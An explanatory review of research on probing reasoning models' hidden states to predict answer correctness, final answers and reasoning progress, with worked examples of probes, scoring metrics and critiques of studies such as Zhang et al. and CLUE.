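# Hidden-state signals of reasoning progress and answer correctness in reasoning models

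## What is read from a reasoning model, and how a reading is scored

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. As the model writes, it also computes hidden states, which are large sets of numbers that never appear in the text. Researchers can train small classifiers, called probes, on these numbers to estimate whether an answer in the reasoning is correct, which answer the model will end up giving, and how much of the reasoning is still to come.

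Two practical concerns motivate this work. Reasoning models often continue long after they have reached a correct answer, which researchers call overthinking, and the extra text uses computing time. Developers also hope to supervise models by reading their chains of thought, which works poorly if the text lags behind the computation that produces it. On easy questions that mostly test recall, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, could decode a model's final answer from its hidden states well before a second language model, which saw only the text, could predict it.

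### A trace and its intermediate answers

The trace is the whole chain of thought that a model writes for one attempt at one problem. The model produces it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and a marker at the end separates it from the final answer. Take the question of how many whole numbers there are from 15 to 60, counting both ends. An invented trace might run:

> The numbers run from 15 to 60. 60 minus 15 is 45, and both ends count, so add one: 46. Wait, does adding one count 15 twice? Try a smaller case: from 3 to 5 there are 3, 4 and 5, which is three numbers, and 5 minus 3 plus 1 is 3. That fits. So the answer is 46.

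The model then gives 46 as its final answer. The first 46 in the trace is an intermediate answer, meaning a candidate answer to the original problem that appears before the final one. The 45 is not an intermediate answer because it is only a step in the calculation. A prefix is everything in the trace up to a chosen point. The prefix that ends at the first 46 contains 20 of the trace's 60 words. The remaining 40 words raise a doubt and resolve it without changing the answer. It is harder to judge at word 20 than afterwards whether those words are a waste, since the same doubt could have revealed a real mistake.

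### Hidden states and a linear probe

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) for the token, updates it with information from that token and the ones before it, and passes it to the next layer. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model from 2023, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. The model uses the last layer's vector to predict the next token, but hidden states also contain other information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists earlier work that recovered sentence structure, factual knowledge and the correct answer when the model's output was false.

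A linear probe is about the simplest device that can pick out such information. It multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With a toy hidden state of (2, −1, 0.5), weights (0.8, 0.5, 2) and a constant of 0.1, the weighted sum plus the constant is 1.6 − 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 2.2, and the sigmoid of 2.2 is about 0.9. For a probe that predicts whether an answer is right, this means an estimated 90 percent chance that it is. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total penalty over labeled examples. If p is the probe's output, the penalty is −log p when the answer was right and −log(1 − p) when it was wrong, so an output of 0.9 adds about 0.1 in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

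Researchers run the model, record its hidden states, and fit the probe to these recordings. The weights stay frozen, and the probe does not affect the model's text. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compares a probe to a stethoscope, which picks up sounds from outside without asking the patient anything. The method requires access to the activations, so outside researchers can apply it only to models whose weights are public.

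More complex probes may have a small layer between input and output, or combine the hidden states of many tokens. When Boppana and colleagues tried to predict a final answer, linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, but an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token in the prefix, succeeded. A complex probe may learn the task from its own training data, in which case a high score partly reflects what the probe learned and not only what the hidden states encode.

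### Three readings that can disagree

A correctness probe estimates the probability that an answer is right, whether or not the trace has stated it yet. Its training labels come from an answer key. A final-answer probe predicts which answer the model will give, right or wrong, and its labels are the model's final answers. Boppana and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so their probe assigned probabilities to four options. A progress probe predicts what fraction of the trace the model has written so far. Its labels come from the length of the finished trace, which is unknown while the model is still writing. Its output is a plain number and needs no sigmoid. The weight vector of a linear progress probe, called the thinking progress vector (TPV), can also be used to steer the model.

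In the trace above, perfect probes at word 20 would report that 46 is correct, that the model will answer 46, and that the trace is one third complete. Now suppose that another attempt at the same question goes like this:

> The numbers run from 15 to 60. 60 minus 15 is 45. Wait, check by adding back: 15 plus 45 is 60. That fits. So the answer is 45.

At the first 45, a perfect correctness probe would give a score near 0. If almost any continuation from this point would end at 45, a perfect final-answer probe would give 45 a probability near 1. The progress reading would be about 0.4. Stopping the trace here because of the final-answer probe would save 17 words but still give the wrong answer. A trace could just as well state the correct answer, 46, at word 20 and then end with the wrong answer, 45, because of the doubt about counting 15 twice.

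Real probes can also be wrong about what they predict. In one example from Boppana and colleagues, a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90 percent. The trace then turned to a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. The 90 percent seems to have described the state of the computation fairly well at that point, but it was a poor prediction of the final answer. Such cases are rare on easy benchmarks, and when a model is nearly always right, researchers have little chance to tell a correctness probe from a final-answer probe.

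### How to score a probe

Accuracy, the share of cases a probe labels correctly, can mislead when most cases have the same label. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected intermediate answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 84 percent were right. A probe that labeled every one of these answers as right would be 84 percent accurate. Researchers therefore rely on three other measures for correctness probes.

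AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a probe ranks answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can reach 1 even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

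Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a probe falls short of it. Researchers sort the predictions into bins, compare the average score in each bin with the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. If a probe scores ten answers at 0.9 and eight of them are right, the gap is 0.1. Papers use different bin conventions, so small differences in ECE mean little.

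The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a probe that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. It rewards both good ordering and good calibration. Three imaginary probes on the same ten answers, eight right and two wrong, show how the measures come apart:

| Scores | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
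|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all ten | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.170 |
| 0.8 for all ten | 0.5 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.6 for the right ones, 0.5 for the wrong ones | 1 | 0.42 | 0.178 |

The probe in the middle row has perfect calibration and the best Brier score, but it does not distinguish between answers. The bottom probe separates right answers from wrong ones without error, despite having the worst calibration and Brier score. Stretching its scores would repair it, whereas no adjustment of the scores would help the other two probes.

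AUROC and Brier score can also disagree on real data. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on trivia questions to predict whether a 52-billion-parameter model could answer them, then tested it on other tasks. On arithmetic it had an AUROC of 0.928 and a Brier score of 0.194. On Python programming its AUROC was much lower, at 0.687, but its Brier score was better, at 0.164. A single score for a probe is therefore hard to interpret, especially on a task it was not trained on.

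Progress probes are usually scored by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and true fractions. If a probe guesses 0.35, 0.5 and 0.55 at points 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 of the way through, the errors are 0.1, 0 and 0.2, and their mean is 0.1. For comparison, a probe that always guesses 0.5 has a mean absolute error of 0.25 over evenly spread positions.

### From questions and statements to traces

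Probing dates to about 2015, when researchers used it to look for grammatical properties in word representations (Belinkov 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). Kadavath and colleagues applied a related idea to correctness. They sampled 30 answers per question from a model and trained it to predict the share that would be right, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They fine-tuned the whole model along with the added classifier, so this was not yet a reading of a frozen model. They also worried that the classifier might be learning how hard a question is for anyone. Two models with different training data each gave higher scores to the questions that only they could answer, but by only about 6 percentage points. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the model unchanged. They ran 6,084 true and false statements on six topics through it, trained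 a small network on the hidden states from five topics, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71 percent for one model and 83 percent for another, against 50 percent for guessing. Direct prompts to the weaker model reached at most 56 percent. The classifier was trained only on affirmative statements, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) cites later work in which it failed on negated ones, so it had learned something narrower than truth in general.

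Both studies took one reading per question or statement, but a reasoning trace gives a reading at every token and often contains several intermediate answers, each of which researchers can label as right or wrong. They can watch the reading change as the trace grows and act on it, for example by ending the trace. Reasoning models may also carry a stronger signal. Zhang and colleagues found that a probe trained on an ordinary chat model did much worse at judging answers to math problems than one trained on a reasoning model from the same base. They suspect that training on long traces strengthens the signal, which is plausible, but they compared only one pair of models on one dataset.

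### Information that a probe can extract and information that the model uses

A good score shows that the probe can extract information from the hidden states, but not that the model uses that information in its later computation. Belinkov attributes this problem to researchers training the probe separately, after the model and for a different task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a hidden state may carry information left over from earlier processing.

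Experiments on grammar show that probes can recover properties that a model makes little use of. Belinkov describes work by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as parts of speech from a language model's hidden states, and found that removing a property that probes read easily did not always do the model much harm. In contrast, Giulianelli and colleagues found that nudging hidden states in the direction a probe indicated made the model better at matching verbs to their subjects. Whether a model uses a property therefore has to be tested separately for each property, with an intervention. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats interventions as the way to check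 that a system uses what a probe finds.

For reasoning models, this distinction determines how to interpret overthinking. Suppose a correctness probe gives the first 46 a score of 0.95 and the trace continues for another 40 words. The model may not use the signal at all, or it may use it, say to choose between competing answers, and continue anyway because its training rewarded checking. The probe's score is consistent with both explanations. Zhang and colleagues found that ending traces at a high probe score saved 24 percent of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, and they concluded that the models encode correctness but fail to exploit it. Their result shows that the models make poor use of the signal when deciding where to stop, but not whether they use it elsewhere in the computation.

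A signal can also come too late to be useful. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". Those words are hard to finish truthfully, so a hidden state that marks the statement as false may not appear in time to prevent it. Timing matters less in a reasoning trace, because the model can take back in one sentence what it wrote in the last. This makes it possible to use the signal, but doesn't show that using it improves answers. Kirin found a signal of coming correctness in a 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model and tried to use it to improve answers, by pushing the hidden states along directions taken from probes, among other methods. None of the attempts produced better answers, though they cover only one small family of models and the methods that Kirin tried.

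## Training a probe to judge intermediate answers

Training a correctness probe on reasoning traces requires thousands of intermediate answers, each paired with a hidden state and labeled right or wrong. Traces come without labels, and they mix candidate answers with partial results and revisions, so most of the work is splitting the traces and grading the pieces. Zhang and colleagues published a complete procedure in April 2025, with results for six models on four sets of problems.

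### From a trace to labeled examples

They split each trace into paragraphs at the blank lines. A paragraph that contains one of seven expressions ("wait", "double-check", "alternatively", "make sure", "another way", "verify" or "to confirm") starts a new chunk, which runs until the next such paragraph. These expressions tend to mark where a model starts a new approach or goes back over an old one.

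Zhang and colleagues then give the chunks and the problem's correct answer to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which extracts the result each chunk reaches, if there is one, and labels whether it matches the correct answer. They merge chunks that contain only reflection with the nearest chunk that has a result, so every remaining chunk has one answer and one label. They also record the hidden state of each chunk's last token at the reasoning model's last layer. If each sentence were its own paragraph, the trace about the whole numbers from 15 to 60 would give two chunks, one up to the first 46 and one from "Wait" to the end. Both reach 46, so both would be labeled correct.

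Zhang and colleagues instructed Gemini to check whether a chunk reaches a result "at the end", but did not require that the result answer the original problem. A chunk that stopped at "60 minus 15 is 45" could therefore be labeled "wrong", although the subtraction is correct and the model had not yet offered an answer. A probe trained on such labels would partly learn to tell finished calculations from unfinished ones. The paper reports no comparison between Gemini's labels and human ones, so it is hard to say how often this happened. When merging attaches reflection to an answer, the last token of the merged chunk also comes after the reflection, and the hidden state there may already encode doubts about the answer.

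### A small network and a weighted loss

The probe is a two-layer network. It computes *d* weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state *h*, replaces the negative ones with zero (the ReLU function), and combines the results into a probability:

p = σ(ReLU(h W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂)

W₁ and W₂ contain the weights, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. Zhang and colleagues tried 16 and 32 for *d*, and also 0, which stands for a linear probe without the middle step. Training minimizes this loss over N answers, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

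Loss = −(1/N) Σ [ w · α · y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

Without w and α, this is the ordinary loss for a predicted probability. The weights are added because strong models get most answers right, so a probe could achieve a low loss by giving every answer a high score. The factor w is the number of wrong answers in the training data divided by the number of right ones. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems, 77 percent of the answers were right, so w was about 0.3. The factor α is tuned, and 2 worked best in this case. Each right answer therefore counted 0.6 times as much as a wrong one, and the right answers together had twice the total weight of the wrong ones. With α at 1, the two groups would have had equal weight.

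Weighting should harm calibration. If 80 percent of a group of similar answers are right and correct answers get a weight of 0.6, the score that minimizes the loss is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.2), or about 0.71. The measured calibration error for this model and dataset was only 0.03, so either the effect was small or another error offset it.

For each model and dataset, Zhang and colleagues tried 216 combinations of learning rate, α, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and *d*. Among the ten probes with the best accuracy on held-out training data, they chose one with the smallest *d*. This gave a linear probe in 15 of 24 cases. The rule favors linear probes, since it selects one whenever any are in the top ten, but the result still shows that a weighted sum is often about as good as a larger probe.

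### Results on new problems of the same kind

Five of the six models were "R1-Distill" models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by training open Llama and Qwen models to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1. The sixth, QwQ-32B, learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, AIME (a difficult American high-school competition) and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. Up to 1,000 training problems per dataset gave about 4,200 to 9,000 chunks for each distilled model. The test problems were separate; for AIME, the training problems were from 1983 to 2024 and the test problems from 2025.

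Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.7 everywhere and above 0.9 for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME. Probes did better on math than on logic, and better on larger models. The claim of above 0.7 everywhere is slightly overstated, because the paper's transfer results give 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on KnowLogic. The AIME result rests on 104 answers from only 25 problems. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, but Zhang and colleagues discarded every trace longer than 30,000 tokens, and the problems this removed were probably among the hardest.

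They also state that calibration error stayed below 0.1, but six of the 24 values in their table are 0.10 or higher, and the largest is 0.14. Four of the six are for AIME. Small test sets tend to inflate calibration error because chance moves the share of right answers in each bin, which may explain part of the excess on AIME. Test set size cannot explain the 0.13 for QwQ-32B on MATH, where the test set had 500 problems.

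On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B had a calibration error of only 0.03, but its yes-or-no judgments were nearly useless. It labeled 99 percent of the right answers as right, but also nearly all of the wrong ones. Its macro F1, which weights right and wrong answers equally, was 0.49, compared with about 0.45 for labeling every answer as right.

### Moving a probe to other problems

A probe is more useful if it works on problems unlike those in its training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell below gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets.

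| Training data | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes trained on GSM8K and MATH are almost interchangeable on those two datasets. The GSM8K probe is close to chance on KnowLogic, but even the probe trained on KnowLogic reaches only 0.67. The signal is therefore weak on these questions even without transfer.

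On AIME, a probe trained on AIME answers has an AUROC of 0.80 and a calibration error of 0.10. The probe trained on KnowLogic ranks AIME answers just as well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its calibration error is 0.31. This is likely because correct answers are much rarer in the AIME test set. In the KnowLogic training data, 44 percent of answers were correct, while the accuracy, precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report for the AIME probe imply that only about 12 percent of the AIME test answers were. A probe that kept scoring as if 44 percent were correct would be about 0.32 too high on average, close to the observed error. Base rates can't fully explain the errors, because the GSM8K probe was trained on data with 71 percent correct answers and had a lower calibration error on AIME, 0.25.

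This kind of failure is fairly easy to repair by rescaling the scores with a modest number of labeled answers from the new dataset. Without this repair, using a fixed cutoff to end traces is dangerous, because the same score would imply quite different chances of a correct answer on MATH and AIME. Correct answers are also rare on AIME, so the AIME probe itself looks worse than its AUROC suggests. Its Brier score is 0.11, about the same as always predicting a 0.12 chance of being correct.

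How well probes transfer between datasets varies a lot by model. For the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.98 on AIME, again on 104 answers. For QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH scored only 0.55 on GSM8K, though both datasets are math. The appendix with these numbers lists identical in-distribution scores for every model, apparently a copying error, so readers cannot tell how much each probe's score dropped on the new dataset.

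### The comparison with a chat model

Zhang and colleagues took the weak result for a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as a hint that training on long traces strengthens the signal. But its probe was trained on rather different data from the probe for the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model. The chat model writes one short solution per problem, so each solution counted as a single chunk, and the probe read the last token of the whole output. That gives at most 1,000 training examples, against 6,259 for the reasoning model. To make the comparison closer, Zhang and colleagues also tested the reasoning model's probe on final answers alone, but this probe had still been trained on all the chunks.

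The texts also differ. By the time a reasoning model gives its final answer, it has often solved the problem several times, and its hidden state may reflect whether the attempts agreed, whereas the chat model has made only one attempt. A probe could therefore do better on the reasoning model because the text before the answer is more informative, even if training had not improved how the model represents correctness. A cleaner test would be to run the same traces through both models and train a probe on each model's hidden states. The current comparison shows that correctness is easier to read at the end of a reasoning model's long trace than at the end of a chat model's short solution, but it doesn't show why.

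### Clustering whole traces

Trained probes can pick up accidental patterns in their training data. In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead use a classifier that has no trained weights. They record a model's hidden states at every layer at the markers that open and close the reasoning trace, then subtract the opening states from the closing ones to represent how the reasoning changed the model's state. They average these differences over 10,000 traces that ended in a right answer and, separately, over 10,000 that ended in a wrong one, which gives two centroids. For a new trace, they measure the distance from its difference to each centroid at every layer, average the distances over the layers, and give the trace the label of the nearer centroid.

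Suppose the method uses one layer, each state has two numbers, and the centroid is (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 2) for wrong answers. A new trace at (2.5, 1.5) is 0.7 away from the first centroid and 1.6 away from the second, so the method classifies it as right. For a single layer, this rule is the same as a linear probe whose weight vector runs from the wrong-answer centroid to the right-answer centroid. The method still needs labels, and it judges a whole trace and its final answer, not the intermediate answers.

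The main tests used two models trained with reinforcement learning, Nemotron-1.5B and Polaris-4B. The last column of the table below gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common label, computed from each model's average accuracy.

| Model and test | Traces that were right | Accuracy of CLUE | Accuracy of the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0% | 80.9% | 55.0% |
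| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 85.2% | 65.0% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 81.1% | 79.2% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 77.7% | 75.4% |

The centroids carry a lot of information on the weaker model. On the stronger one, CLUE is about 2 percentage points more accurate than labeling every trace correct, though it does catch many of the wrong traces. Liang and colleagues compare it with GPT-4o as a judge, which was right on about 59 percent of Nemotron's traces when it saw only the final solutions.

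They also used the distance to the right-answer centroid to rank 64 attempts at each problem, and let the 16 best vote. This raised Nemotron's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 56.7 percent (17 of 30 problems), with all 64 voting, to 70.0 percent (21 of 30). On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they used centroids that still came from math problems. The vote's accuracy rose from 56.6 to 59.6 percent for Polaris and did not change for Nemotron. Polaris's top-ranked attempt was right 52.5 percent of the time, worse than a random attempt (55.2 percent).

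Liang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning produces clearly separated states for right and wrong reasoning, and that models trained by imitation largely lack this separation. In one experiment, they ran one model's traces through another model and ranked them by the second model's hidden states. Ranking an imitation-trained model's outputs by Polaris's hidden states gave 83.3 percent accuracy, against 80.0 percent using the model's own states, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test. The conclusion also fits badly with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who got working probes from five distilled models, all trained by imitation. Centroids may miss a signal that a trained probe can find, because even when the average states for right and wrong traces lie close together, a probe can give weight to the few directions in which they differ reliably.

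### Judging single steps

An answer can be wrong even though most of the steps that led to it are right. In the counting example, "60 minus 15 is 45" is a correct step, but 45 is the wrong answer. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva et al., 2025) trains a probe to judge individual steps. The probe takes the hidden states of every token in the step from all layers, compresses them, passes them through a small transformer that combines information across tokens, averages over the tokens and outputs the probability that the step is right. It has fewer than 10 million parameters, which is many more than a linear probe but far fewer than a process reward model, the usual tool for this job. A process reward model is a separate language model, typically with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained to grade steps from their text.

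For training, Ni and colleagues generated three solutions to each of 10,800 math problems. In one version, DeepSeek-R1 labeled every step, and in the other, the model under study labeled its own steps. Both judges saw the correct final answer. Labeling cost about $200. DeepSeek-R1's labels agreed with human labels 95 percent of the time on one set of math solutions and about 90 percent of the time on 1,000 steps from other tasks.

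They score the probes by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the probe flags. Random scores get a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of wrong steps, rather than the 0.5 they would get on AUROC, so the baseline was 0.17 on MATH and 0.52 on a trip-planning task. With Qwen3-8B, the best process reward model averaged 0.514 on three math datasets, and the best probe averaged 0.498. On planning and general-knowledge questions, which neither had trained on, the probe averaged 0.667 and the reward model 0.595. Probes trained on self-graded labels did slightly better than probes trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels, even though DeepSeek-R1 also graded the test.

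The transfer from math to planning looks much better than the transfer from math to logic that Zhang and colleagues found, but the comparison is loose because the metrics, models and probes all differ. Qwen3-8B also ran in non-thinking mode here, with instructions to put each step on a separate line. Long traces aren't divided this neatly, so Ni and colleagues treat each sentence in them as a step.

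### A score that needs no labels

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, went further and dropped the labels too. Their score, StALT, measures how much the hidden states move while a model writes. For token *t* and layer *l*, one quantity is the distance between the hidden state and that of the previous token at the same layer, Δtime. The other, Δlayer, is the distance between the hidden state and the same token's state one layer below. Each layer gets a weight that grows with its Δlayer, and the weighted movement is averaged over all tokens:

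W[t, l] = exp(Δlayer[t, l]) / Σₖ exp(Δlayer[t, k])

StALT = average over t of Σₗ W[t, l] · Δtime[t, l]

Suppose a model has two layers, and for one token Δlayer is 3 at the first layer and 1 at the second, while Δtime is 10 and 4. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the token contributes about 9.3. In real models, Δlayer differs so much between layers that nearly all the weight goes to one layer. Furuya and Tanimura varied how sharply the weights favor the layer with the largest Δlayer. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH, the AUROC stayed at 0.777 over a very wide range and dropped to 0.725 only when all layers counted equally.

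In reasoning models, traces that end in a correct answer tend to have a higher StALT. Furuya and Tanimura tested five reasoning models on five datasets. The AUROC for the three Qwen3 models was 0.69 to 0.84 on math problems. For the two ordinary models, it was only 0.54 to 0.59.

Traces with right answers are also shorter on average, so token count is an obvious baseline. The table lists the AUROC of StALT first and of token count second, treating shorter traces as more likely to be right. MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice exam.

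| Dataset | Qwen3-8B | SmolLM3-3B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.69 |
| MATH | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.63 |
| GPQA | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.72 |

StALT predicted correctness at least as well as token count in 13 of 15 comparisons on the Qwen3 models, where Furuya and Tanimura first noticed the pattern, though its advantage was usually small. Token count was the better predictor in every comparison on the other two reasoning models. To show that StALT measures more than length, they grouped traces of similar length and found that it still predicted correctness within the groups. They report this check only for Qwen3-4B on MATH, so it doesn't cover the models where token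 count did better.

When Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to a set of math problems, its accuracy on those problems rose slightly and StALT fell steadily. They interpreted this as a shift from computation to memorized patterns. Whatever the cause, the same StALT value does not mean the same thing in two versions of one model. StALT may help rank a model's traces where no labels exist, but a researcher with even a few hundred labels should probably prefer a trained probe, and should always count the tokens first.

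### Correct sums behind wrong outputs

None of these methods shows whether, when the model gives a wrong answer, its hidden states contain the right one or only a sign of an error. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied this with sums such as 327 + 471, whose answers can be checked exactly without a grader. They gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that writes numbers one digit at a time, and recorded the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the first digit of the answer. They selected 800 sums so that the model got half of them wrong.

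One set of probes learned to predict the first digit that the model would write, and reached about 92 percent accuracy in the last layers. A second set learned to predict the first digit of the correct sum, and also reached over 90 percent. The model was wrong half the time, so a probe that copied its output would have been only about 50 percent accurate. To reach 90 percent overall, a probe has to be right on about 80 percent of the sums that the model got wrong, even if it makes no mistakes on the others.

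The probes might have done the addition themselves, since the hidden states also contain the two numbers to add. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5 to read the digits of those numbers, with 88 to 100 percent accuracy. Probes could predict the correct sum well only in much deeper layers, but if they were adding, they should have succeeded as soon as the digits were available. This is good evidence that the probes were not adding, but it is not conclusive, because the deeper layers may contain partial results that make the rest of the sum easy for a probe. Sun and colleagues favor the modest interpretation that the hidden states hold partial, noisy information about the correct sum, which the probe refines and the model fails to use fully.

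Comparing the two predictions gives an error detector. If the digit the model is about to write differs from the predicted correct digit, the answer is probably wrong. Most detectors of this type were over 90 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Detectors trained only on bare sums also worked on simple word problems in which the model wrote its steps as equations. They were about 85 percent accurate on these problems, nearly as good as detectors trained on them.

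Sun and colleagues then used a detector to flag suspicious steps and sent the model back to them with a message, for example that the step looked wrong. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. With the best messages, the model corrected only 21 of the 178 wrong steps and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. The experiment covers addition in one small model, with similar results for subtraction and for a second small model, but a sum is much simpler than an answer to a competition problem.

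### Layer, token, labels and size

Zhang and colleagues read the last layer because its vector, which produces the next token, is easy to obtain. Other results give some support for using a deep layer. The detectors of Sun and colleagues performed near chance in the early layers and leveled off in the last few. Liang and colleagues found that the centroids for right and wrong traces move apart with depth and are usually farthest apart near the last layer. But hidden states also tend to get larger with depth, which by itself would push the centroids apart. Using all layers avoids having to choose one, but for a model the size of Llama 2 7B, the probe would have to read about 131,000 numbers per token instead of 4,096.

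The last token of a chunk is a natural place to read the hidden state because the model has processed the whole answer by then, although Zhang and colleagues could partly predict correctness several paragraphs earlier. But the last token also comes right before the next paragraph, which may begin with "Wait". Because the probe uses the last layer, it reads the same vector from which the model predicts whether to write "Wait". Some of the apparent correctness signal could therefore reflect the model's tendency to continue reasoning. Averaging over all tokens of a step, as Ni and colleagues do, makes the probe less dependent on the last token, though it may also dilute the signal.

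A program can label final answers reliably and with little compute by comparing them with an answer key, but only where the answer has a fixed place and format. Intermediate answers appear in the middle of prose, so a language model has to find them, and the probe is trained on its mistakes too. Ni and colleagues measured 95 and 90 percent agreement for their judge, which gives a rough idea of how common such mistakes are. In a dataset where only 16 percent of answers are wrong, a few percent of mistaken labels can spoil a good share of the wrong-answer examples.

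Larger probes are more flexible but need more data. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 weights and a network with *d* = 16 has about 65,600. The MATH training set had 6,259 chunks, and Zhang and colleagues set aside a fifth of them for validation. Even the linear probe had almost as many weights as training examples, which explains why they needed weight decay and stopped training early. In the arithmetic study, the shape of the probe mattered more than its size. A linear probe that output the digit as a single number failed at every layer, because the hidden states arrange the digits in a circle, with 9 next to 0. A probe that read the angle on that circle, using two weight vectors, did as well on the bare sums as a network with 512 hidden units.

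## Predicting success before an answer is written

A correctness probe can also predict, before the model writes an answer, whether that answer will be correct. In the counting example, the probe could use the hidden state after "60 minus 15 is 45, and both ends count", before the model writes 46. Researchers label that hidden state by letting the model finish and grading its answer.

The maximum accuracy is lower for forecasts than for judgments of a finished answer. Models usually pick each token at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prefix can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If 70 percent of the continuations end in a right answer, the best possible forecast is a 70 percent chance of success. A probe can also forecast well without using any information about the reasoning, for example by learning only which questions are hard.

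### Partway to the next answer

Zhang and colleagues tested how early their signal appears within a chunk, the stretch of a trace that leads up to one intermediate answer. They recorded the hidden state at the end of every paragraph in a chunk and gave each paragraph the label of the chunk's answer. They trained a probe on these states for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH. The probe's accuracy peaked at 79 percent. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower halfway through and 5 points lower at the 95 percent mark.

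That makes roughly 65, 69 and 74 percent. Labeling every chunk as right would be 77 percent accurate on the training data. The test problems were probably a little harder, since the main probe's accuracy, precision and recall on them imply that about 70 percent of the test answers were right. The probe beats that 70 percent baseline by about 9 points at its best, but doesn't beat it in the first half of the chunk.

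The early hidden states may still carry a signal. The weighted loss pushes scores down, which lowers accuracy when most answers are right. That shift doesn't affect AUROC, which also rose as the answer approached. Calibration error reached its minimum of 0.03 at about 60 percent of the chunk, when accuracy was still well below its peak. Nearly constant scores can be just as well calibrated, so the low error is weak evidence that the probe can tell chunks apart.

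Another difficulty with calling this a forecast is that roughly 85 percent of the chunks came after an earlier answer in the same trace. The 491 test problems produced 3,380 chunks, or about seven per trace. Models often reach the same answer again, so a probe that reads the start of the fifth chunk may be detecting whether the fourth answer was correct. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for first chunks alone. Kirin's answer-free tests are one attempt to deal with this problem.

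### The first few tokens of a trace

Probing the very start of the trace avoids reading answers the model has already written. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) ran Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode on 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH, as rated by the dataset. At ten points between 4 and 512 tokens into the trace, he averaged the last layer's hidden states over the latest four tokens, compressed the result to at most 128 numbers and fitted a linear probe to predict whether the final answer would be right. He trained on 80 percent of the problems and tested on the rest.

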